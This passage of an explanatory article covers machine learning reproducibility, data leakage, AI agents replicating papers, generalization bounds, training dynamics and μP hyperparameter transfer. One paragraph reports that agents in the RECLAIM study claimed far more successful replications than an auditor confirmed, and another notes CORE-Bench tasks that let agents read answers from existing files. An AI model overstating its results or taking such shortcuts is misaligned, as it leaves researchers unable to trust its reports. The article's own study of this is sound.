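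There is less evidence on the details that matter most for tuning. Coakley and colleagues recorded whether papers describe their experimental setup, but not whether they report search ranges, the number of seeds or error bars. A paper could meet all seven criteria and still compare a heavily tuned method with an untuned baseline.

When settings are missing, replicators have to guess. When Ravi and colleagues retrained an image network called TRUNK, they found no specific hyperparameters for one of the three datasets, CIFAR-10, so they used the settings for a dataset of house numbers, even though TRUNK's principal author was helping with the study.

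### Checklists and automatic checks

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR has invited an optional statement since 2022. An earlier study by Pineau and colleagues found that code sharing became more common when NeurIPS and ICML introduced checklists. But sharing was already rising, so it is more useful to compare the trends before and after the checklists were introduced.

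Coakley and colleagues made that comparison for seven items at each of the five conferences. Reporting improved faster after the checklist in only 15 of the 35 cases, no more than chance would produce. They found no evidence that checklists sped up the improvement, except in the reporting of hardware.

NeurIPS looks different from the rest, however. The table shows how many percentage points each item gained or lost per year there.

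| Item reported at NeurIPS | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Experimental setup | −0.8 | 3.1 |
| Data split | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Software versions | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Pseudocode | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Open code | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Open datasets | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Five of the seven trends improved, and NeurIPS has the longest record since its checklist began. At ICML, the trend after the checklist is only the difference between two years. So the checklist may have worked at NeurIPS, although evidence from one conference picked after seeing the results is weak. Even there, the checklist doesn't seem to have sped up code sharing.

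Some research code comes with automated tests or example runs that could catch accidental changes to an experiment. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, tested these safeguards by making small deliberate changes to published code. Each change added one to the random seed, allowed newer versions of a software library, stopped balancing the classes when splitting the data, or altered the number of cross-validation folds (the parts of the data that take turns as the test set).

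Only 13 of the 39 cases ran at first, and repairs to their software environments brought the total to 24. One of the 24 changes made no difference. The existing checks caught two of the other 23, both changes to software versions. Most of the checks only confirmed that the program finished without an error.

The checks missed all four changed data splits in the main batch of cases. This is more worrying than missing a changed seed, which isn't necessarily a fault because a sound conclusion should survive a new seed.

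### Leakage

A paper that reports everything and comes with working code can still be wrong because of leakage, where information about the test examples reaches the model before the test. In a 2023 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields that use machine learning.

In one of their cases, political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple and much older method. But the political scientists had filled the many gaps in their dataset using the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

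Filling in missing data can leak the outcome into a model's inputs. Suppose a country's income is missing for some years, and a program estimates it from records that are similar in several ways, including whether war broke out. Test years in which war broke out then tend to get incomes typical of other war years. The model can partly predict the outcome from these filled-in incomes, which it couldn't do for a future war.

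If a data leak inflated the original score, rerunning the code would reproduce the inflated score. To find the leak, someone has to examine how the researchers prepared the data. Tuning every model equally doesn't help either, because a flexible model may benefit more from the leak than a simple one and rank higher as a result.

### AI agents as replicators

A person may need more than a week to replicate one paper, so several groups now use AI agents. When authors have released working code, agents can usually rerun it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench, where an agent has to run a paper's code with the data provided and answer questions about the results. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and several others solved 38.

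Those scores depend partly on how the tasks were chosen. CORE-Bench uses only projects that someone has already confirmed will run, a bias that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also points out. Before Nadgir and colleagues revised the benchmark, 20 of its tasks also allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. But agents did save time in a small randomized experiment with 20 machine learning and social science papers, where people who worked with an agent finished about twice as fast.

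Agents do much worse on papers that nobody has screened in this way. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they fixed in advance one number for the agents to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget. Four agents tried each paper once. The best success rate was 41% for papers with code, data and trained weights, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it also had to write the code.

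Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or made a mistake long before they ran out. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents' own verdicts were also unreliable. They claimed success in 128 runs, while a separate AI auditor judged 73 successful. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the auditor found only 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, claimed 19 and the auditor found 27.

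These rates are probably too low for the best current agents, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. Published PaperBench scores are probably too low for them as well. In that benchmark, agents try to replicate 20 papers from scratch and earn points on a detailed rubric. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports an average score of 29% for GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, and 34% for the best system tested. These scores are shares of the rubric's points, so they don't mean that the agents fully replicated a third of the papers.

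Two much larger efforts in 2026 examined papers accepted by ICML. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Participants found real errors, including a flawed theorem and code that used a different loss function from the one described in the paper.

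The other effort, by the company SAI, covered all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SAI completed its checks on 105 papers and reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in eight. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) gives the same two counts but out of 92 papers, those with at least five checkable claims. With either total, SAI reproduced more than 80% of the claims in fewer than one in ten papers.

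Some of the failures were clearly the authors' responsibility. 程 describes a paper whose main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but the version its authors released trained 6.31%. Four other papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

### What a failed replication means

A failed reproduction does not necessarily mean that a paper is wrong. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an AI agent to check 133 figures and tables from 36 papers before a conference published them. The agent produced no output for 85 of the 133, but it classified 68 of those failures as requiring no fix from the authors. For example, a full run might take longer than the 30 minutes allowed, or the authors might have said in advance that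 they could share only part of the data.

Human reviewers approved 20 requests for corrections or explanations and eventually closed them all, although some results remained unverified. The audit's findings depended partly on information from the authors. The agent recommended action on 58% of the results in the ten papers involved when it had the authors' notes on what their code could reproduce, and on 72% when Dong and colleagues repeated the audit without those notes. Raff's success rate had also risen, to 84%, after he contacted authors.

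Replicators also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues mention that the organizers of the ICML event withdrew one accusation because the agent had compared running times in different units. Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, the participant JIghomena took on a paper about running language models efficiently across cloud and local devices, but measured how many of ten mathematics problems Claude Haiku could solve. The entry did label its results as toy-scale.

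Even a competent attempt can miss the published number by chance. In 76 of the runs by Salunkhe and colleagues, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. The researchers can't tell whether the agent, the paper or ordinary variation between seeds and hardware caused the miss. Several runs per paper would help, just as it takes more than one training run to tell two similar methods apart.

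*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that when an automated check traces a number back to its source, it shows only that the paper, code and data agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. The civil war predictions, for example, would have passed such a check.

For now, agents look more useful for finding specific problems than for deciding whether a paper is right. The low error rate in the audit by Iversen and colleagues suggests that people can check a missing file or a wrong setting in minutes. In *ReproRepo* (2026), agents that read the paper and code without running the code found, for about 90% of papers, at least one of the problems that human users had reported. But *Position* (2025) argues that machine learning conferences lack a robust process for correcting the record once an error is found, and that they should create a track for refutations and critiques.

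All these samples also leave out the work that is hardest to check. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded experiments that needed more than 96 hours on a high-end GPU or paid access to a model. Gundersen and colleagues had to drop eight papers, including the 2016 paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. SAI's median cost for fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, and the cost exceeded $100,000 for each of 17 papers.

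The largest language models are even harder to replicate, because their developers usually publish neither the training code nor the data. Outsiders can test the finished models but can't check whether the same training process would produce them again.

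## Theory: what is guaranteed and what is explained

A mathematical guarantee would be a good substitute for repeating training runs that almost nobody can afford. But theories of deep learning offer several different things, and it is easy to mistake one for another. For a network that classifies pictures, they might look like this:

- A guarantee before training: whatever the pictures show, a network of this size trained on 50,000 of them will do at most five points worse on new pictures than on the training pictures.
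- A guarantee from testing: this trained network got 4% of 10,000 new pictures wrong, so its true error rate is very probably between 2.6% and 5.4%.
- An explanation: the network does well on new pictures because of some property of the pictures or the training method, and it will do badly when that property is missing.

A test gives a guarantee without explaining anything, and an explanation can be correct without guaranteeing any particular result.

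### Guarantees before training

The classical guarantees assume that the training and new examples are independent random draws from the same source. The true error is the error rate over that whole source.

If someone fixes a network's weights before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the network's true error exceeds its measured error on n random examples by more than ε. That chance is at most e^(−2nε²). With 50,000 examples, the chance of a gap above one percentage point is at most 1 in 22,000.

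Training breaks this argument because it chooses the weights by looking at the examples, and some of the possible networks will fit those examples by luck. The remedy is to require the inequality to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are |H| of them, the chance that at least one is misleading is at most |H| times e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

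true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A million weights of 32 bits each have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 15. The formula therefore guarantees an error rate of no more than about 1,500%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

### Networks that memorize random labels

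Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* why the usual, more refined measures of the size of H could not rescue the classical approach. One of them, Benjamin Recht, co-wrote the alchemy speech a year later. The team replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with random ones, so that a frog might be labeled a truck, and trained standard networks on the relabeled pictures without changing any hyperparameters.

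| Network | Real labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training time increased by only a small factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

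For Inception, the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with real labels and 90 points with random ones, even though the architecture, the number of examples and the training method were the same. A bound that depends only on those things has to hold in both cases, so it can't guarantee a gap of less than 90 points. Rademacher complexity, a popular measure, is defined by how well a class of models can fit random labels, so it is close to its maximum for these networks. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change the result, can't give a tighter bound either, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

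Weight decay and random image cropping, two common precautions against memorizing, don't explain the difference either. Without them, Inception's test accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%. Weight decay can matter, though, since AlexNet failed to fit the random labels with it on.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table have. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a blog post about the episode, describes cautious optimism in early 2016 that researchers would work out in what sense trained networks are simple. The post describes its title as an exaggeration. The experiment rules out bounds that ignore the data, but not bounds that depend on the network that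 training produced.

### Bounds for compressed networks

Suppose someone can compress the trained network to 8,000 bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. Only about 2^8,000 networks have descriptions that short, so ln|H| drops to about 5,500 and the added term to 0.24. If the compressed network misclassifies 2% of its training examples, its true error is at most 26%. This guarantee is loose, but random guessing among ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time.

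This bound can also distinguish the two cases in the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels with ten possible values contain about 166,000 bits of information, so no network that has memorized them all can be compressed to 8,000 bits. At 166,000 bits, the added term is above 1 and the bound is vacuous again. The disadvantage is that nobody knows before training how far a network will compress.

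*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound in 2017 for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits. That bound applies to a network whose weights vary randomly. Later bounds for language models apply to compressed versions, such as a copy of Meta's LLaMA2 with two bits per weight, and may not hold for the originals.

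*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the pretraining loss of the open Pythia language models. In a typical case, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, the training loss is about 2 and the bound allows the loss to be up to 1.8 higher, or 3.8. Random guessing gives about 11. A model choosing evenly among about 7 tokens would have a loss of 2, and one choosing evenly among about 45 would have a loss of 3.8. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than the measured performance but far better than random guessing.

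The bound covers other tokens that might have followed the passages in the training data, but not new documents. Earlier bounds for whole documents required compressing models more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded their performance. Other methods give weaker bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.8 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, compared with 15.6 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.4. With less calibration data, the bound rose to 20.1, which is vacuous.

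The tightest bounds are for fine-tuning, where only the change to an existing model counts towards the description. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a "teacher" version of a model with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They then trained a "student" with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above that of the original model. The penalty in the formula implies that the whole change fits into about a kilobyte.

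The argument requires that the original model not depend on the training questions, but many of those questions come from public collections that the model may have seen in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound fails if the model is used on a different kind of data, and that nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for much larger models.

None of this explains why networks that fit their training data perfectly so often do well on new data. A common answer is that training tends to find a simple network among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the classical theorems are about simple classes of models, whereas the newer accounts call an individual network simple because, say, its weights are small or its description is short. They argue that no theorem connects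 those properties with good results on new data.

The compression bound holds for any code chosen in advance, even one that gives short descriptions to bizarre networks. It limits the role of luck because few networks can have short descriptions, whether or not those networks are simple in any ordinary sense. It does not explain why networks trained on real data compress so well. Finzi and colleagues admit that their argument shows that the trained models contain relatively little information but not why.

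### What a fresh test set guarantees

If the only goal is to measure how good a trained network is, testing is much more effective. The network was fixed before anyone ran it on the test set, so |H| is 1. Allowing for errors in both directions, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 test items and 95% confidence, that is 1.4 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so the margin is the same for networks of any size. This is a worst-case margin, and for a network with an error rate of about 5%, the usual approximation gives only 0.4 points.

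Zhu and colleagues also note that their bound's penalty for description length disappears when the data played no part in choosing the model. They had more than 400,000 examples in every subject. Setting aside 10,000 of them for testing would have given a tighter guarantee than theirs, and it would also have applied to the uncompressed teacher.

The guarantee has conditions, however:

- The test items must come from the same source as the data the network will meet in use. This is hard to arrange. Scores fell on the benchmarks that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, probably because the new pictures were slightly harder.
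- Nobody may use the test set to choose the network. If researchers keep the best of 625 configurations by test score, |H| is 625 and the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points. Even that is too small if they looked at some test scores before deciding what to try next, because the formula assumes a list fixed in advance.
- The items must be independent. A hundred frames from one video tell much less than a hundred separate pictures.
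- The margin applies to the overall error rate. For a group with only 100 of the 10,000 items, it is about 14 points.

The guarantee also covers only one set of trained weights. If someone trains another network with the same recipe and a new seed, they have to test that network as well.

### Learning rate and curvature

Theory has had more success in describing what happens during training. In the one-weight example, the curvature h was fixed, and training diverged if the learning rate η exceeded 2/h. In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Simon and colleagues describe how, when every step uses all the training data, sharpness typically rises and then stays at or just above 2/η. It levels off near 100 with a learning rate of 0.02, and near 200 with a learning rate of 0.01. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues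 demonstrated this in 2021 and named it the edge of stability.

In the 1990s, LeCun and colleagues' recipe was to measure the curvature of the loss and choose a learning rate to suit it, but at the edge of stability the curvature itself adjusts to the learning rate during training.

By the one-weight arithmetic, training at the edge should easily tip over into divergence. A loss with two weights, ½yx² − ay, shows why it need not. Here a is a small positive number, and the curvature in the x direction is y itself. One step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

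- x becomes (1 − ηy)x
- y becomes y + η(a − ½x²)

While y is below 2/η, x shrinks towards zero and a slowly pushes y up. Once y passes 2/η, x overshoots by more at every step, just as the single weight did. But when ½x² exceeds a, y starts to fall, and it keeps falling until it is below 2/η and the swings in x die down. The curvature therefore rises and falls around 2/η, because the overshooting brings it back down. In 2022, Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this effect.

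In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen and colleagues went further by averaging out the oscillations to get a smooth path. Along this path, the network moves downhill as if the loss included a penalty for curvature. The hyperparameters determine the penalty's form and strength. According to Simon and colleagues, a group that includes Cohen, the smooth path closely matches the real one for several optimizers on realistic networks.

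*Edge Flow* (2026) points out that the averaged path holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. In real training, however, the sharpness overshoots and oscillates when it first reaches that value, and settles somewhat above it once several directions are unstable. A revised model in the same paper reproduces the overshoot and part of the offset.

These results let people predict the sharpness of a new run from its learning rate alone, which passes the first of the four tests. But they apply to training on all the data at once, whereas large models train on random batches. No one has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Knowing how the learning rate affects curvature also isn't enough to predict which learning rate will produce the best model.

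### Learning rate and batch size

A second result is useful in practice. If SGD works well with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 512 with a learning rate of 0.2 and half as many steps should produce nearly the same model.

A batch of size B gives the true gradient plus a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/B. Over k steps at learning rate η, the weights move by about kη times the gradient, and the variance of the accumulated error is proportional to kη²/B. Doubling B and η while halving k leaves both the movement and the variance unchanged.

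Adam needs a different rule because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. When random error dominates, that size is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the batch size, so bigger batches already produce bigger steps in the right direction. The learning rate then has to grow only with the square root of the batch size. For example, it doubles when the batch size quadruples. Malladi and colleagues argued for this rule in 2022.

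This explanation does fairly well on the fourth test, which is whether it shows when the method will fail. The derivation of the rules assumes that the gradient hardly changes over the steps being merged, which stops being true when the steps get too large. The rule for Adam also fails once batches are so large that random error no longer dominates.

Neither rule determines which batch size to use. Someone who cared only about finishing in the fewest steps would use the whole dataset for every step, and someone who cared only about total computation would use one example at a time. Most people want something in between, and theory can't determine how much extra computation they would accept to finish sooner.

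### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the start of a science they call learning mechanics. It would predict averages over many weights without following each one, as statistical physics does with particles. They offer five lines of evidence.

Mathematicians can work out exactly how some simplified networks learn. For example, a network that has no nonlinear functions and starts with tiny weights learns the strongest patterns in the data first. In a two-layer network of this kind, a pattern four times as strong as another emerges in about a quarter of the time.

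Networks also become simpler to analyse as they approach infinite width. Their behaviour in this limit depends on how the output is scaled. If the output is divided by the square root of the width, the network's internal signals barely change during training, whereas if it is divided by the width, they change and the network learns features of the data.

The third line of evidence is that simple formulas describe some overall quantities well, such as the sharpness at the edge of stability or the fall in loss as models grow. The fourth is progress in separating the effects of different hyperparameters, for example through the batch-size rules.

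Finally, different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. This evidence is less clear because how similar two networks seem depends on how we measure similarity.

One of Simon and colleagues' guiding ideas, shared by many theorists, is that a real network approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. On this view, limited size saves money but generally makes the results worse. They say that finding a general benefit of limited size that nothing else could provide would refute the idea.

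They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by arguing that deep learning has only recently become successful, that there is now far more to measure, and that other sciences took decades too. They accept that a full theory of large language models is a long way off, but think that theories of small parts can already be useful. In response to sceptics who think the data explains deep learning's success, they agree that a theory of data is needed alongside a theory of learning. They also doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve the problem, and argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

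The paper says that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". Its list of open problems includes why Adam and Muon beat SGD on language models and whether theory can eliminate hyperparameters altogether.

### The critics

*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post by the same writer as the post about Zhang's paper, calls the practical applications weak and says the field has mostly explained things people already knew. The main exception is μP, a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and starting weights as a network gets wider, but the reviewer notes that people can also derive it from toy models or by experiment. Engineers had told the reviewer that the theory was not useful for large language models. The programme also does not aim to work out what algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit that network.

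The charge that theory explains results after the fact is partly fair. Researchers observed the edge of stability before they could explain it, and the linear batch-size rule began as a rule of thumb. But a late explanation can still yield new predictions, and the account of the edge of stability has been accurate enough for other researchers to measure where it fails.

One theorist answered the reviewer by comparing deep learning theory to physics before the Second World War. Nobody could fully explain the sun then, the theorist argued, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the physicists' methods were wrong. The reviewer replied that physicists already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy. In the reviewer's view, deep learning theory has found some statistical regularities but has only a rudimentary idea of how training produces capable systems.

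Another reader, commenting on *Quick Paper Review*, argued instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best models, the answer probably lies in the data. The reviewer replied that the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory must take the data into account. But the data can't be the whole answer, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, even a sympathetic researcher who works in that field writes that no existing theory of data is satisfying. The researcher also doubts the popular idea that networks generalize well because training finds regions of low curvature, and suspects that low curvature merely accompanies some more basic property.

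The review's writer partly retracted it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, having learned from further reading that μP came out of years of cumulative work on very wide networks, not one person's flash of insight, and that this work had made predictions that held up in practice. The writer still considers a theory of why trained networks generalize, which features they learn and why some architectures work "far from established".

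## Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Trying 625 configurations of a model that takes months to train is impractical, so developers tune a small model and carry its settings over to the large one. This works only if they know how the best settings change with size. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting the settings as a model grows. It is a good test of theory because researchers derived the rules mathematically, and others have since checked whether the rules work for the reasons given in the derivation.

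### Where the rules come from

The width n of a network is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the products. The starting weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Dividing the typical starting weight by √n therefore keeps the sum about the same size at every width.

The changes that training makes to the weights add up instead of cancelling. Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, set by the learning rate η, in a direction determined by the sign of the gradient. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input. If the unit's output should rise, Adam raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones, so all n products increase the output. The output changes by about η × n times the typical size of an input. To keep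 that change constant as n grows, the learning rate has to fall as 1/n.

Suppose every input has size 1 and every weight moves by the learning rate, η = 0.001. One step then changes the output by 0.256 at width 256 and by 4.096 at width 4,096. Dividing the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625, brings the change in the wider network back to 0.256.

The embedding layer can keep the same learning rate at any width. It is a table with n numbers for each token, and the network looks up the token's row without summing over the n numbers, so each number in the output changes by η whatever the width. The weights in LayerNorm, a step that keeps a network's internal signals to a standard size, can also keep the same learning rate because each weight rescales a single number.

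In the standard parameterization (SP), all layers share one learning rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) formulates SP so that this rate falls as 1/n, where n is the width, as the hidden layers require. This makes SP easy to compare with μP. The table gives the rules for AdamW, with the change from width 256 to width 4,096 in brackets.

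| Setting | Standard parameterization | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 1/n (÷ 16) | 1/n (÷ 16) |
| Learning rate, last layer | 1/n (÷ 16) | 1/n (÷ 16) |
| Learning rate, embedding | 1/n (÷ 16) | constant |
| Learning rate, LayerNorm | 1/n (÷ 16) | constant |
| Typical starting weight, hidden layers | 1/√n (÷ 4) | 1/√n (÷ 4) |
| Typical starting weight, last layer | 1/√n (÷ 4) | 1/n (÷ 16) |
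| Attention scores | divided by √d | divided by d |

An attention score measures how relevant one token is to another by multiplying the matching entries of two lists of d numbers and summing the products. μP divides the score by d because the two lists come from the same input and tend to line up during training, so the products add up instead of cancelling.

This derivation keeps the size of the changes constant, but it does not prove that the best learning rate is the same at every width. People first established that by experiment. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof only in 2026, and it covers linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calculates how much is lost by using a narrow network's best constant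 rate on a wider one trained for just as long, but again only for linear networks.

### The original demonstration

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained a small image network at different widths. Under the standard parametrization (SP), the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate either gave very bad results on the widest one or made training diverge. Under the maximal update parametrization (μP), the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

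The team then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the pretraining. The team also used settings from a 13-million-weight model to train BERT-large, which has 350 million weights. The resulting model beat BERT-large's published results, and the tuning took about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once.

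These results show that μP is useful, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation behind it. GPT-3's published results are a fairly easy baseline to beat, since Wen and colleagues later found that changing only the learning rate could make the GPT-3 recipe up to twice as fast on a small model. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the tuning itself rather than from μP.

*Tensor Programs V* went too far in arguing that μP should be the only parameterization that allows transfer across width. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), Everett and colleagues questioned one of μP's assumptions in a large set of experiments in 2024 and arrived at a different parameterization that did no worse. The 2026 paper also says that researchers still disagree about whether settings carry over to deeper networks.

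The 2022 paper acknowledged other limits. Its evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time was only experimental, and came only from transformers, the standard architecture for language models. It also listed dropout and weight decay as settings that don't transfer, and weight decay turned out to matter a great deal.

### The part played by weight decay

AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Its updates push the weights away from zero. If the updates pointed in random directions, each would add η² to the average squared weight, while the decay would remove 2ηλ times that average. The two balance when the average squared weight equals η/(2λ). A typical step is then √(2ηλ) times the size of a typical weight, so in the long run only the product of learning rate and weight decay matters.

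This makes it important what happens to λ when μP cuts the learning rate.

| Network | Learning rate | Weight decay | Long-run step, relative to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 16 times as wide, same weight decay | 0.0000625 | 0.1 | 0.35% |
| 16 times as wide, weight decay raised 16-fold | 0.0000625 | 1.6 | 1.4% |

μP's derivation calls for smaller relative steps in wider networks, as in the second row. Yet several groups had found that learning rates carry over well only if people raise the weight decay, as in the third row. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, confirmed this on language models with up to a billion weights and looked for the reason.

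The derivation assumes that the changes to a layer's weights align with its inputs while the weights themselves do not. If so, a 1% change in the weights affects the output more in a wide network than in a narrow one, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. Kosson and colleagues measured this factor during training and found that it started as predicted but soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, a wide network needs weight changes of the same relative size as a narrow one, and raising the weight decay produces them.

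Kosson and colleagues trace the failure mainly to batch size. With a single training example, the change to the weights is proportional to the input, so the two line up perfectly. In a batch, the changes made for the other examples also shift each example's output. The theory was designed for networks whose width is much larger than the batch size, but they used batches of about a million tokens and layers with at most 6,144 inputs. Early in training, the assumption still holds because the examples pull the weights in similar directions, but it soon fails.

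On this account, μP's practical effect is to make the early training steps smaller. The wide network in the third row begins with steps a sixteenth as large, relative to its weights, as it would take without μP. The difference fades as the weights approach their balance. When the researchers left out μP's cut in the learning rate and added a warm-up that rises exponentially, they got most of the benefit. An ordinary linear warm-up was not enough, even when it lasted for half of the run. The exponential warm-up can need its own tuning and was slightly less stable at high learning rates, so the researchers still consider μP with raised weight decay a good method.

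All of this concerns AdamW, though weight decay also mattered in Qiu and colleagues' rule for carrying Muon's settings to larger models.

### Sixteen combinations of the rules

The first table shows four differences between SP and μP: the embedding rate, the LayerNorm rate, the last layer's starting weights and the attention scores. Each can be switched on or off separately, which gives 16 combinations. In May 2026, Kalra and Barkeshli published tests of all 16 on language models of eight widths from 128 to 2,048, with 20 learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay.

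To judge how well a learning rate carries over, they fitted one formula to the final losses for each combination:

loss = L∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½·C·n^γ · (ν − ν∞ − B·n^(−β))²

Here ν is the logarithm of the learning rate. The first two terms are the lowest loss possible at width n, which falls towards L∞ as the network gets wider. The last term is the penalty for missing the best learning rate, which itself settles at ν∞. They derive three measures from this:

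- **Predictability error** is the average squared gap between the formula and the losses in the experiments. If it is large, results from small models are a poor guide to large ones.
- **The robustness exponent**, κ = α − 2β + γ, concerns someone who uses the limiting rate ν∞ at width n. It compares the resulting penalty with the loss that extra width could still remove. The ratio changes as n^κ, so a negative κ means that such errors matter less and less in wider networks.
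- **The loss gap** is how much higher L∞ is than for the best combination.

A combination can do well on one measure and badly on another. SP with a constant LayerNorm learning rate had the best predicted loss at large widths, but its predictability error was about ten times that of ordinary SP, so the prediction was unreliable.

Ordinary SP did better than its reputation suggests. Its κ was −3.5, compared with −2.6 for μP, and its loss gap was only slightly worse. The signs of these κ values are more reliable than their exact sizes, because the best learning rate under μP hardly changes with width, which makes β hard to estimate. But SP's predictability error was three times as large as μP's, because training became unstable near the best learning rate.

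Changing only the embedding layer's learning rate fixed this. SP matched μP on all three measures when its embedding rate stayed constant as width grew, and μP became unstable when its embedding rate fell with width. The last layer's starting weights made almost no difference in SP. If the embedding rates match at width 256, SP's shared rate at width 4,096 is a sixteenth of the rate μP gives the embedding layer. This predictably slows training, but it is still unclear why it also makes training unstable. The early steps matter most. When Kalra and Barkeshli slowed the embedding layer partway through a μP run, the final loss was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, with larger increases the earlier they did it.

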